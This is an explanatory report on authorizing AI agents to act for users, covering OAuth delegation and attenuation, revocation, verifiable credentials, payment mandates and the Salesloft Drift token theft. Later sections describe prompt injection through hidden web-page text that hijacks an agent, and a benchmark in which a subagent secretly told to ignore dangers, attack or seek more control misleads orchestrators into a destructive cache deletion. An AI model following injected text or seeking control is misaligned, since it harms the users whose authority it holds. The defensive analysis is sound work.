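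OAuth doesn't automatically let the airline tell Alice from her agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two kinds of token. With an impersonation token, the agent is "indistinguishable" from Alice within the rights the token grants. A delegation token names both of them, so the airline knows the agent is acting for Alice. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that using unmodified OAuth for agents leads developers to reuse the user's own token or rely on broad, permanent access keys.

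### Three tokens for three claims

South and colleagues build their framework on OAuth and OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that tells a service who has logged in. Alice first signs in with an OpenID provider, a company that runs such logins. She then registers her agent with the provider, or her operator does so automatically, and issues a delegation token. The framework uses three tokens:

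| Token | What it asserts | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | Who Alice is | The OpenID provider |
| Agent ID token | Which agent this is, and possibly its abilities and limitations | The paper names no signer, but the agent's owner controls its keys |
| Delegation token | That Alice lets this agent do certain things under certain conditions | Alice |

The delegation token refers to the other two, for example by including a digest of each, so an impostor can't combine Alice's delegation token with a different agent's ID. The token can also include an address where the airline can check whether Alice has withdrawn her permission.

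In ordinary OAuth, the authorization server signs the token, and the airline relies on the server to report Alice's approval correctly. A signature from Alice is more direct evidence, but she needs her own signing key, and the airline needs a reliable way to learn which key is hers. Kasselman and colleagues leave the signing to the server.

South and colleagues also suggest putting the tokens inside verifiable credentials, which can work without a shared login provider.

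### What Alice's token contains

OAuth's original permissions are short labels, such as "change bookings", that cannot specify a price. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, added structured permissions that can specify details such as a €45 payment to a particular merchant. The authorization server shows these details to the user for approval and attaches them to the token.

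In simplified form, Alice's token could look like this:

```
issuer:      login.airline.example
subject:     Alice
actor:       agent-7f3
audience:    bookings.airline.example
permission:  action     change flight
             booking    X7Q4LM
             max price  200 EUR
             max uses   1
             deadline   Friday 23:59
agent key:   0ZcOC...
expires:     today 10:15
```

The token's subject is the person the agent acts for, and its audience is the service that should accept it. Suppose the agent asks at 10:05 to move the booking to Thursday for €195. The airline checks the issuer's signature, the audience, the expiry time and the agent's key. It then checks that the permission covers the request and accepts the request. If the agent asks for a €260 flight, the airline refuses. Ordinary software compares the price with the permitted limit, so a hijacked model can't get past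 this check with persuasive text.

The token expires at 10:15 although Alice has given the agent until Friday. A short lifetime limits the damage if something goes wrong, and the agent can get a new token from the server while her permission lasts. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, recommends a lifetime of 15 minutes and allows at most an hour.

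A signature alone can't enforce the limit of one use. If the agent presents the same valid token twice, it could buy two €200 changes unless the airline or the authorization server keeps count. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth's delegation mechanisms don't provide permissions that depend on what the agent has already done. They also don't restrict combinations of permitted actions. An agent that may read Alice's travel documents and send email for her could email her passport number to a stranger without exceeding either permission.

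### From a sentence to a permission

Alice didn't write any of those fields. She told her agent to make the change by Friday and spend at most €200. Friday is her deadline for making the change, but a model could take it as the last day she is willing to fly. She also didn't say whether the €200 includes a seat fee.

South and colleagues consider plain language alone too imprecise to enforce. They propose that a language model translate the user's instruction into structured rules, which the user reviews and corrects before conventional software enforces them. In their example, a user lets an agent work on one project's folders, except the financial ones. The model lists the folders each rule covers, and the user checks the list.

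South and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent can access, since files, accounts and websites are easier to list than tasks. This works well for an instruction like "booking X7Q4LM" but poorly for one like "choose a sensible flight". They leave to future work how reliably instructions can be translated into access restrictions. Kasselman and colleagues expect the agent to work out which permissions its task requires before asking for them, but their draft doesn't cover how.

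Cryptography can't correct a model's mistake in translating Alice's instructions into a permission. Zhou and Zhang observe that a model may choose the original scope, while cryptographic methods stop later delegations from widening it. If the model mistakenly writes €2,000 and Alice doesn't notice, the airline will receive a properly signed permission for €2,000.

The airline's software also limits what Alice can specify. Lodderstedt and colleagues require an authorization server to reject any permission type or field it doesn't recognize. If the airline has no field for departure times, Alice can't use the token to rule out the 5:40 a.m. connection. Another airline may have that field but define it differently, so her agent may not be able to reuse the same description there.

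### Asking Alice again

If the cheapest change costs €240, the agent needs further approval. Kasselman and colleagues suggest requesting it through an existing protocol, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent asks the authorization server for more access, and the server contacts Alice directly, for example through an app on her phone. If she agrees, the server issues a token that covers the higher price.

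Kasselman and colleagues say that clicking "yes" in the agent's own window isn't enough. The operator controls that window, so the airline would have only the operator's software as evidence of the click. A confirmation there has to lead to an approval that the authorization server can verify. They also acknowledge that CIBA fits poorly when an agent needs approval halfway through a task, and that this may require further design work.

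Frequent requests can also cause what South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue," where users grant permissions without reading them properly. But a system that asks less often may fail to recognize that an action is sensitive. South and colleagues suggest fixed rules for routine actions and prompts for unusual or risky ones. With her €200 limit, for example, Alice doesn't have to approve every cheaper fare.

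Structured permissions should help a little, because "Pay €240 to change booking X7Q4LM" is easier to judge than "Manage your bookings". But the token can show only that someone who was signed in as Alice approved the request. If she approves prompts out of habit, she may approve one from the stranger's agent, and the airline will receive a valid token for it.

### Tying the token to one agent

The "agent key" field in Alice's token allows proof of possession, for which Sweeney uses a standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The agent's software makes a key pair, and the server puts a digest of the public key in the token. For each request, the software signs a short statement that names the request's method and address. The receiving server checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the digest. Someone who copies only the token can't sign these statements.

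This resembles the signed requests of Web Bot Auth, except that a Web Bot Auth operator may use one key for all its customers. Sweeney recommends that each agent make a new key pair for every session. Alice's agent and the stranger's would then have different keys even if they ran the same model for the same operator, and only her agent's key would appear in a token she approved.

Operators that run thousands of agents need a way to tell them apart. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from an Anthropic employee, proposes giving each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. The platform signs the agent's requests for tokens through a separate issuer for each customer account. A service can then tell which customer's agent is asking, but it still needs to know what that customer permitted.

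None of this identifies the model. Sweeney's token request has an optional field for the model's name, but the agent fills it in, and the credential remains valid if the operator switches models. This hardly matters for Alice's airline, because her permission doesn't depend on the model.

### Passing part of the permission to another agent

Agents often give parts of a task to other agents. Suppose Alice's agent finds a Thursday flight for €180 and asks a booking agent to make the change. Alice's agent could hand over its own token, but the booking agent would then have permission to spend €200 on any flight. If the token required proof of possession, the booking agent would need the private key too.

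Token exchange, the method that Jones and colleagues define, avoids this. The software sends the authorization server two tokens, one that carries Alice's permission and one that identifies the booking agent. The server checks both and issues a third:

| Field | Token of Alice's agent | Token of the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Alice | Alice |
| Actor | agent-7f3 | booker-22, after agent-7f3 |
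| Flight | Any | Thursday at 14:10 |
| Highest price | €200 | €180 |
| Expires | 10:15 | 10:12 |
| Key | Alice's agent's | The booking agent's |

The new token is an example of attenuation, because every limit is at least as strict as before. If K₀ is the set of actions Alice permitted, K₁ the set in her agent's token and K₂ the set in the booking agent's token, attenuation requires

K₂ ⊆ K₁ ⊆ K₀.

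Token exchange can narrow a permission, but it doesn't have to. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that a program can request and receive a token with more permissions than an earlier agent in the chain held. Sweeney therefore requires the server that issues tokens to check that each new permission is narrower than the last.

Checking that €180 is less than €200 is easy, but other comparisons depend on the service. Permission to change a record may include permission to read it at one company but not at another. Lodderstedt and colleagues say that no standard method can compare every pair of structured permissions, so the server needs rules for each type.

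Macaroons, an older kind of token, avoid the trip to the server. The holder can add a restriction, such as "Thursday only", and compute a new signature from the old signature and the added text. It passes on the new signature but not the old one. The recipient can add further restrictions but can't remove one, because it can't work backward to the earlier signature. However, the server doesn't see each transfer, which makes it harder to cancel permissions quickly, so Sweeney keeps the server involved.

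The actor field also records who passed the permission to whom. Its outermost entry names the booking agent, and the entry inside it names Alice's agent. Jones and colleagues treat the entries for earlier agents as information only and tell services to base access decisions on the current agent. The airline can use the full list to investigate a complaint, but shouldn't refuse the request because it distrusts agent-7f3.

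The list can even be false. Sweeney describes a weakness reported to the IETF's OAuth mailing list in February 2026. Suppose a compromised booking agent also works for Bob. It could send the server a token carrying Alice's permission and another identifying Bob's agent. The server might then issue a properly signed token that lists Bob's agent as acting for Alice, though no such delegation took place. Sweeney's remedy is a signed receipt for every transfer, containing the IDs of the old and new tokens, the identities of both agents and the narrowed permission. The server can trace these receipts back to Alice's original approval.

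### Taking a permission back

At 10:06 Alice decides to keep her original flight and cancels her agent's permission. The booking agent may still be able to change the flight. In the standard by Jones and colleagues, a token exchange doesn't closely link the new token to the old one, so canceling the old token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one.

Even canceling a single token can take time to take effect. An airline that checks the issuer's signature itself may not learn of the cancellation before the token expires. It could check the token with the authorization server at every request, but this adds calls and makes the airline depend on the server being available. Kasselman and colleagues treat short token lifetimes as an alternative to explicit cancellation, and describe notifications that tell services when permissions or risks have changed.

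Sweeney sets stricter deadlines. The server has one second to cancel a token and five seconds to cancel every token derived from it. The server should also limit a chain to five transfers, since longer chains are harder to cancel and audit. These numbers are proposed requirements, not measurements of a working system.

Canceling everything further down the chain is sometimes wrong. If Alice and Bob both send work to the same booking agent, Alice's cancellation shouldn't end the permission Bob gave. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that removes individual links and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another independent chain of permission leads to it.

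Cancellation only stops future actions. If the booking agent changed the flight at 10:05, Alice has to ask the airline to change it back.

### Who enforces the limits?

Separate standards exist for these steps, and several groups are trying to combine them. In June 2026 the IETF added agents that act for users to the work of its OAuth group (*Web Authorization Protocol*, 2026). By September another IETF group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on parts of the problem. For example, *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) combines user consent, proof of possession and attenuation without adding new token fields.

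Sweeney's proposal would work with services that don't support delegation. A delegation server stores Alice's ordinary airline credential and never gives it to the agent. The agent sends its request to this server, which checks that Alice permitted it, calls the airline's service and returns the answer.

This makes the system easier to introduce, but the airline receives only Alice's ordinary credential. It can't check the €200 limit itself, so it has to trust the delegation server to enforce it. That server would also be an attractive target for attackers, because it holds credentials for many people's accounts. Sweeney plans a later version in which services that support the protocol receive the agent's identity and permission directly.

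The model should not be what enforces an agent's limits. Dantuluri and Sundi judge agent systems by whether they prevent an agent from exceeding the permission it received, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. They derive eight requirements from the four threats in *Delegation Without Trust*, which include token theft and the confused deputy, and assess whether existing systems meet those requirements by default.

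They ran LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, with a script in place of the model. For two similar toolkits, CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code. They also read the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The three toolkits met none of the eight requirements. MCP did better:

| Requirement | MCP |
|---|---|
| Every permission can be traced to a person's approval | Partly |
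| Each transfer can only narrow a permission | No |
| A stolen credential doesn't work for another program | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | Partly |
| Canceled permissions stop working promptly | Partly |
| A tamper-evident record covers every sensitive action | No |
| Software outside the model makes the decisions | Partly |

Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that the three toolkits are vulnerable to all four threats. They rate MCP as vulnerable to three and partly protected against the fourth, token theft, because each MCP token works only at a particular server. The toolkits aren't presented as authorization systems, and developers can add the missing checks. The MCP ratings are uncertain because another table in the paper gives different ones for key changes, cancellation and records.

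Real installations may be less secure than the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet that found over 40% offered tools without any login. The survey researchers also tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that checks every call between an agent and its tools. It stopped all four attacks, withstood 11 attempts to defeat its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens they tried. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it held a broad bearer token.

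The average is low mostly because the broker allows only the delegated actions and the simulated tasks were small. The tests didn't include a live model or connect the broker to any of the toolkits. Dantuluri and Sundi, whose employer sells a related product, haven't released the broker's code.

The broker stops a confused deputy, in this case a hijacked agent, from going beyond its permission, but it would let through the 5:40 a.m. connection because that is within Alice's terms.

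## What do verifiable credentials add?

Alice's token depends on a login. Suppose she booked through a travel agency and has no account with the airline, which knows only the name and date of birth on her booking. If she carries a verifiable credential on her phone, such as a digital identity document, she could use that to authorize her agent instead.

### From the issuer to the airline

The issuer of a credential signs statements about a person or thing, called the subject. The holder keeps the credential and presents it to the verifier, here the airline, which checks it. The holder is often the subject, but W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023) gives the examples of a parent holding a child's credentials and an owner holding a pet's. An agent can likewise hold a credential about itself or about Alice.

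Suppose a government office is the issuer. Alice's errand could then go like this:

1. The office checks who she is and signs a credential with her name, date of birth, nationality, address and passport number. The credential also contains a public key, and the matching private key stays in the wallet app on her phone.
2. Her agent writes down the change it wants to make, with the €200 limit and the Friday deadline, and sends this to the wallet.
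3. The wallet shows her the text. If she approves, it signs the text together with the agent's public key.
4. The agent presents the credential and the signed permission to the airline. It also signs a random number that the airline has just sent, to prove that it holds its own private key.
5. The airline checks the signatures of the office, the wallet and the agent. It compares the name and date of birth with the booking, and checks that the office hasn't revoked the credential.

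The stranger can get a credential too, but it would have the stranger's name on it.

To make revocation possible, the office includes a web address and a position, such as 12345, in the credential. It publishes a long list of zeros and ones at that address and changes entry 12345 to a one if it revokes the credential. The airline downloads the whole list, so the office can't tell whose credential the airline is checking. This list entry covers only the identity credential. Alice's permission for the flight needs its own expiry time or list entry in case she changes her mind.

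### Finding the issuer's key

The airline needs the office's public key, which it can find using a decentralized identifier (DID). The identifier "did:web:identity.example" points to a file on the website identity.example that lists the office's keys. Other kinds of DID come from the public key itself, so a program can make one instantly without registering anywhere. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue that such identifiers suit agents, which people can copy and retire at machine speed on platforms with no common registrar.

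A DID doesn't show who its owner is. The stranger can make one and call it "Alice". Some systems record DIDs on a blockchain, which makes the record hard to alter but doesn't make the name true. Blockchains are optional, since W3C lists other places to keep such records, including trusted databases and government ID databases.

### What the airline learns about Alice

The airline doesn't need Alice's address or passport number to change a flight. With selective disclosure, she can show some fields of a credential and hide the rest, although the office signed them all together.

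In the most common method, the office adds random text, called a salt, to each field and computes a digest of the two. It signs the list of digests and gives Alice the fields and salts separately. To reveal her name, her wallet sends the name and its salt. The airline computes the digest and finds it in the signed list. The airline also sees the digests of the hidden fields but can't recover the fields from them. The salt is necessary because some fields are easy to guess. There are only about 200 nationalities, so without a salt the airline could compute the digest of each one and see which matched.

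| Information | Does the airline learn it? |
|---|---|
| Alice's name and date of birth | Yes |
| Her nationality, address and passport number | No |
| Which office issued the credential | Yes |
| What she permitted this agent to do with this booking | Yes |
| What else she has asked her agent to do | No |
| A key and a signature that stay the same wherever she uses this copy | Yes |

The last row shows a weakness. If Alice shows the same credential to the airline and a hotel, the two companies can compare signatures and conclude that they have the same customer, even if she hides every field. The office can reduce this problem by giving her many copies, each with its own key and salts, so she can use a new one every time.

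### Compared with a login provider

A login provider takes part in every login, so it knows which services its users visit. Dublin Core's *Verifiable Credentials* gives this as a reason W3C developed verifiable credentials, which first became a standard in 2019. In the OAuth example, Alice's agent had to ask the server for a new token whenever the old one expired, and each token named the airline. With a verifiable credential, the government office signs once and needn't learn where Alice uses it.

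The airline also doesn't need a connection to the office's login system or a contract with the office, but it does need a reason to believe what the office signs. It also loses some protection, because an issuer that doesn't see each use can't notice, as a login provider can, that someone is suddenly using Alice's account from another country.

### Combining credentials with OAuth

The two approaches can work together. *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues, 2026), an August draft submitted to the IETF, considers an agent from one company trying to use a tool at another. The second company's authorization server has no record of the agent.

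In their design, the agent gives the server a web address as its ID. The server fetches a file from that address, which lists the agent's keys and contains a verifiable credential. The server checks the credential, then applies its own rules to decide what access to give. OAuth already has a draft for such files, but they can hold only a fixed set of fields, anyone can read them, and there is no way to revoke them. A credential can state almost anything about the agent, such as which security audits its company has passed.

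The receiving company keeps control of its own systems. When one agent passes work to another, the second agent can take an action only if the action appears on all four of these lists: what the first agent may pass on, what it did pass on, what the second agent's own credential allows, and what the receiving company allows. For example, if Alice's airline never lets outside agents issue refunds, an outside agent can't issue one even if its credential allows refunds.

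Diaconu and colleagues warn that an attacker who takes over the agent's web address can take over its identity at every company that relies on it. In their diagram, the server seems to check the credential with keys from the file at that address, so the attacker could also replace the credential and its key together. Fetching the issuer's key from the issuer's own DID would avoid this.

The draft also suits companies better than it suits Alice. A credential must include the agent's ID and type, the permissions it may request and the issuing organization. None of these required fields identifies a user, so the credential, like an operator's signature, wouldn't show whether Alice had asked for this change. Another draft, the IETF's *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), puts a specific mandate and its limits into the credential.

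### Payment mandates

Payments are the most concrete use so far. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed documents called mandates to record what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Google donated the protocol in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026).

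The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate specifies what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate specifies how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card. It goes to the company that holds the user's card details, to the merchant's payment processor and sometimes to the card network. The merchant therefore doesn't need to see Alice's payment limits, and the card companies don't need to see what she bought. A digest links the two mandates, so investigators can put them together if she disputes the charge.

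If Alice is at her screen, she approves the exact purchase. If she wants the agent to buy something later, she signs an "open" mandate that contains limits. Hers could look like this in simplified form:

```
type:        open payment mandate
payee:       airline.example
amount:      at most 20000 cents, EUR
pay by:      Friday 23:59
agent key:   QpSyx...
```

She has to approve it on a screen controlled by ordinary code, because a language model could misreport what she is signing. When the agent finds a flight for €195, the airline sends a signed description of the purchase. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for it and presents them with the open ones. Ordinary software at the airline and the card companies checks that €195 is within the limit and returns signed receipts.

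AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to sign a mandate for Alice, which give the merchant very different evidence that she agreed. In one, an outside issuer such as her bank has given her a credential, and her wallet signs the mandate with it, much as in the government example. In the other, the agent's operator asks her for approval and signs with its own key. The merchant then has only the operator's word that she agreed, and has to decide separately whether to trust each operator.

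Alice's errand also shows some gaps in version 0.2. The Checkout Mandate's rule for items lists acceptable products by ID, which works better for a pair of shoes than for "any reasonable flight". Developers can define new kinds of limit, but a merchant must reject a mandate with a limit it doesn't recognize. The AP2 documentation is also inconsistent about units, defining the highest amount as a whole number of cents but giving 100.50 as an example.

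The agent could also try to use one mandate twice, as it could with an OAuth token. The rules forbid it to present an open mandate again until it receives a rejection of the previous attempt, but a malicious agent could ignore this. The specification allows card companies to refuse the duplicate but doesn't require them to.

The most important gap for the airline is that a mandate proves only permission to spend money. In AP2's own example, the user's credential reveals the last four digits of a card, the card network and a credential number, but no name. The stranger could sign valid mandates with their own card and pay €195 to move Alice's flight. A shoe shop has no reason to care who pays as long as the payment is good, but the airline also has to know whether the passenger agreed.

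### The card networks' schemes

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and also gave to FIDO, overlaps with AP2 but can work without it. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardizes how the parties define and communicate a user's consent, while Verifiable Intent standardizes the evidence of that consent. Merchants, card networks and banks can each check the part of the evidence they need.

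Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants recognize agents that Visa has approved. The protocol builds on the signed requests of Web Bot Auth. It comes closer to proving the operator's identity than to providing a signed record of the customer's instruction.

The card networks are now trying to bring these schemes together. EMVCo, the body that manages card payment specifications, has asked for comments on a draft framework. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that it would let the parties to a card payment see information about what the consumer authorized. Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International are also working to make their protocols compatible, according to McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026). A single standard looks unlikely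 to prevail, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one.

### Who may issue a credential?

Anyone with a key pair can issue a credential. The stranger could set up "Official Identity Services" and issue a credential in Alice's name that passes every mathematical check. W3C therefore leaves the decision to the verifier, which has to judge the issuer and the claims under its own policies. The draft by Diaconu and colleagues is stricter. It says a server must keep an explicit list of trusted issuers and must not accept a credential just because the signature is valid. For each issuer, the list should say which credentials the server accepts, what they give access to and when to review the decision.

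This weakens the claim that services need no prior arrangement. The airline doesn't have to connect its systems to the issuer's, but someone still has to investigate the issuer before the first credential arrives. An airline with customers from 150 countries can't easily do that alone. It could buy a list of trusted issuers from a company or use one maintained by a government or industry group. Whoever maintains the list decides which issuers are accepted, much as Cloudflare's critics fear that Cloudflare will decide which agents are accepted.

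Trust in an issuer can also be limited to certain claims. A bank may be a good source for Alice's name but a poor one for whether an agent is secure. The draft also forbids servers from assuming that an outside claim means the same as one of their own.

Governments could solve part of the problem. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that FIDO and the European project WE BUILD see the European Union's digital identity wallets as a foundation for trust in agents. Such a wallet could give the airline good evidence of who Alice is, but Alice would still have to authorize the agent herself.

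No general solution is in use yet. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, says it is still unresolved who is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone would confirm it.

### Do more layers of identity help?

In October 2026, Ramil and colleagues proposed a framework to make agents less dependent on outside issuers. It combines a digest of the agent's model, a record of its behavior, a DID and a signed delegation from its owner. They criticize earlier work for relying on third parties to certify which model an agent runs, and say their digest removes this reliance.

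I don't think it does.

The digest shows which model the owner registered, but the service has no access to the model and so can't check that the agent still runs it. The framework looks for changes in behavior instead. In one example, an agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, and the system raises an alarm at 280 but not at 230. The paper acknowledges that a replacement model would pass if it behaved similarly enough. The framework still relies on issuers, which the paper calls "trusted third parties", such as auditors and model vendors. The paper doesn't say who would check the issuers or how a service would choose among them.

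The signed delegation is more useful to the airline, because Alice issues it herself. But the airline has to know that the DID behind the signature belongs to the Alice on the booking. Ramil and colleagues leave this to existing ways of identifying people. They prove that, under standard assumptions, nobody can impersonate an agent without its private key. The stranger doesn't need to impersonate an existing agent, and can instead register a new one under a new DID for a small fee.

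### Accountability and tracking

If an agent causes damage, the airline wants to know who sent it. A permanent ID for every agent and its owner would help, but like a personal signing key, it would also make Alice easy to track. Diaconu and colleagues warn that every organization that receives a credential can use its identifiers to build a profile, and that the agent's own organization can't prevent this. Their draft also requires a record of each delegation, with the IDs of both agents, the time and the permission, which investigators need but advertisers could also use.

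One compromise is to give Alice a different ID at each service and let only the issuer link the IDs, after a serious complaint. The airline and the hotel then can't use her IDs to match their records, but she has to trust the issuer not to reveal the link for other reasons.

With an anonymous credential, the wallet sends the airline a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the wallet has a valid signature from the issuer without revealing the signature. Each proof looks different, so even the issuer can't match a proof to the credential it signed. The wallet can also prove a single fact, such as that Alice is over 18, while hiding her date of birth.

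A personhood credential uses this method to show that its holder is a real person. The issuer gives each person only one. To let services recognize returning visitors, the wallet can compute an ID from a secret number in the credential and the name of the service:

ID at the airline = digest(secret, "airline.example")

The wallet also proves that it used the right secret. Alice has the same ID every time she visits the airline and a different one at the hotel, and neither company can calculate the ID she uses with the other. If the airline blocks her ID, she can't simply make another.

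This would help against the repeated, unlinked attempts that Sun and colleagues studied, because one person could no longer pose as twenty customers. It may be enough for a service that has to limit free trials or ticket purchases.

A personhood credential wouldn't protect Alice's booking, because the stranger is also a real person and can get one as easily as she can. The stranger's agent could prove that it acts for one real person, but the airline would still have to check whether Alice had given it permission. Alice can't stay anonymous for this errand anyway, because the airline has to connect the permission to the passenger whose flight it is changing.

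## What can go wrong when the credential is genuine?

Suppose Alice's agent carries a token that names her, her booking and the €200 limit, and the airline trusts the issuer that signed it. Even so, a stranger can steal the token, hidden text can hijack her agent, or the agent can exceed her instruction on its own.

### A stranger with Alice's token

If the stranger presents a stolen bearer token, the airline sees a valid signature, the right booking and a price under €200, so it has no reason to refuse. Requiring proof of possession would stop a stranger who has only the token.

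Thieves did this on a large scale in August 2025. Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent for business websites. Many businesses had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records, so Drift held OAuth tokens for those accounts. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then got into Drift's AWS systems and took customers' tokens.

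*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, 2025) reports that the intruder used the tokens from August 8 until at least August 18. The intruder exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and other credentials. The intruder also used tokens for Drift's email feature to get into a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20.

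Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organizations. The Hacker News later reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the breach affected them. The number that lost data is probably between those two figures.

Cloudflare, one of the victims, published a timeline of the theft (Cloudflare, 2025). The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12, then spent several days counting records and studying how the support system worked. On August 17 the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on August 23. The stolen text contained 104 access tokens for Cloudflare's own services. Cloudflare replaced them and found no sign of misuse.

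### Would better tokens have helped?

Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) argues that proof of possession prevents thieves from using stolen tokens. Okta sells login systems that support this method. That is true if the thief gets only the token, but this intruder was inside the systems where Drift kept its tokens and might have found the private keys there too. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained why it stored the tokens there.

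Dantuluri and Sundi found the same limit in their own broker, which accepted a stolen token when the thief could also present the victim agent's identity. Drift could have kept its keys in hardware that signs requests without revealing the keys. The intruder would then have had to send every request through Drift's systems, and would have lost access once Salesloft ended the break-in.

Short token lifetimes would have helped less than they seem to. A 15-minute access token copied on August 12 would have expired long before August 17, but the intruder had also stolen refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. With a working token, the intruder needed only three minutes to take Cloudflare's case data.

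Revoking unused permissions would have protected at least one company. Trend Micro reports that the intruder also breached SpyCloud, a former Salesloft customer, which indicates that nobody had deactivated its token when the contract ended.

A simpler check worked for Okta, which allowed connections to its Salesforce account only from approved IP addresses. Okta's logs showed that someone had tried a stolen Drift token on the account and that this rule had blocked the attempt. Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic should come only from a known list of addresses, so other customers could have used the same rule. Okta adds that many software providers don't offer this feature. Starting in late October 2025, thieves stole tokens from Gainsight, another application connected to Salesforce. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that Okta escaped again.

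Alice's airline could tie her token to her operator's addresses in the same way. This would stop a thief on another network, but not one who runs an agent through the same operator.

### A deputy with two masters

In the second failure, Alice's own agent has the token and the key, but someone else has influenced what it asks for. This is the confused deputy problem, named after a 1988 paper.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the operating system let it write to files there. Users could also name a file where the compiler should put debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler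 did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

The compiler used the company's authority to write its statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file, not whose authority it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a file that also carries the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and couldn't have had one for the billing records.

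Alice's agent is in the compiler's position. It has her authority over the booking, but also reads web pages written by people who have none. If one of those pages contains a hidden instruction and the model follows it, the harness signs the resulting request with the agent's real key. The airline sees the right agent, a valid token and a correct signature. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) likewise notes that signing messages between agents prevents impersonation and tampering, but doesn't protect the recipient when an attacker has compromised the signer.

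A capability would help only partly, because the page doesn't need to supply any authority of its own. It only has to influence how the agent uses Alice's. A narrow scope limits how much harm that can do:

| What the hidden text tells the agent to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Take the 5:40 a.m. connection for €195 | The airline accepts |
| Buy a €900 business-class seat | The airline refuses, because the price is over the limit |
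| Change the name on the ticket | The airline refuses, because the token covers only a change of flight |
| Email Alice's passport number to a stranger | The airline never sees the request |

To stop the 5:40 connection, Alice would have to see the exact flight before the airline confirms it, or her permission would have to include a departure time. Only the harness or the email service can stop the message in the last row, which is outside the airline's control.

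### When an agent trusts a label

Other things besides hidden text can mislead an honest agent. An agent that gives work to subagents has to decide which of their answers to act on. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether the subagents' labels affect these decisions, using TrustFork, a benchmark of 1,890 tasks built for the study.

In each task, an orchestrator, the agent in charge, can consult four subagents. Three try to help the user, while the fourth has a secret instruction to ignore a danger, carry out an attack or seek more control. Each subagent has a label, which may show its model, whether that model is a top or a cheaper version, or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. The labels may be true, swapped or hidden. The researchers ran eight models as orchestrators in up to three harnesses and obtained 27,826 valid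 runs.

In one run, a user asked the orchestrator to free disk space with a cleaning tool that deleted every cache directory. The orchestrator let a subagent run the tool after the subagent was falsely labeled as belonging to the orchestrator's model family. Another subagent checked the tool only after the deletion.

In runs where another subagent contradicted the risky answer, the orchestrator still acted on that answer 72.0% of the time on average. The rate was between 48.0% and 100% across the 16 combinations of model and harness. When orchestrators in the main harness could choose how many subagents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any answer.

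The orchestrator obtained the risky answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. Mao and colleagues attribute the increase to the labels, but in some of their examples the set of models behind the subagents also changed, so the labels may not explain all of it.

The researchers then tested three defenses with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. They hid the labels, attested them (gave the orchestrator proof that they were genuine), or required a check before any change. The table shows how much harm remained at the end, with higher scores being worse.

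| Harness | No defense | Hidden labels | Attested labels | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

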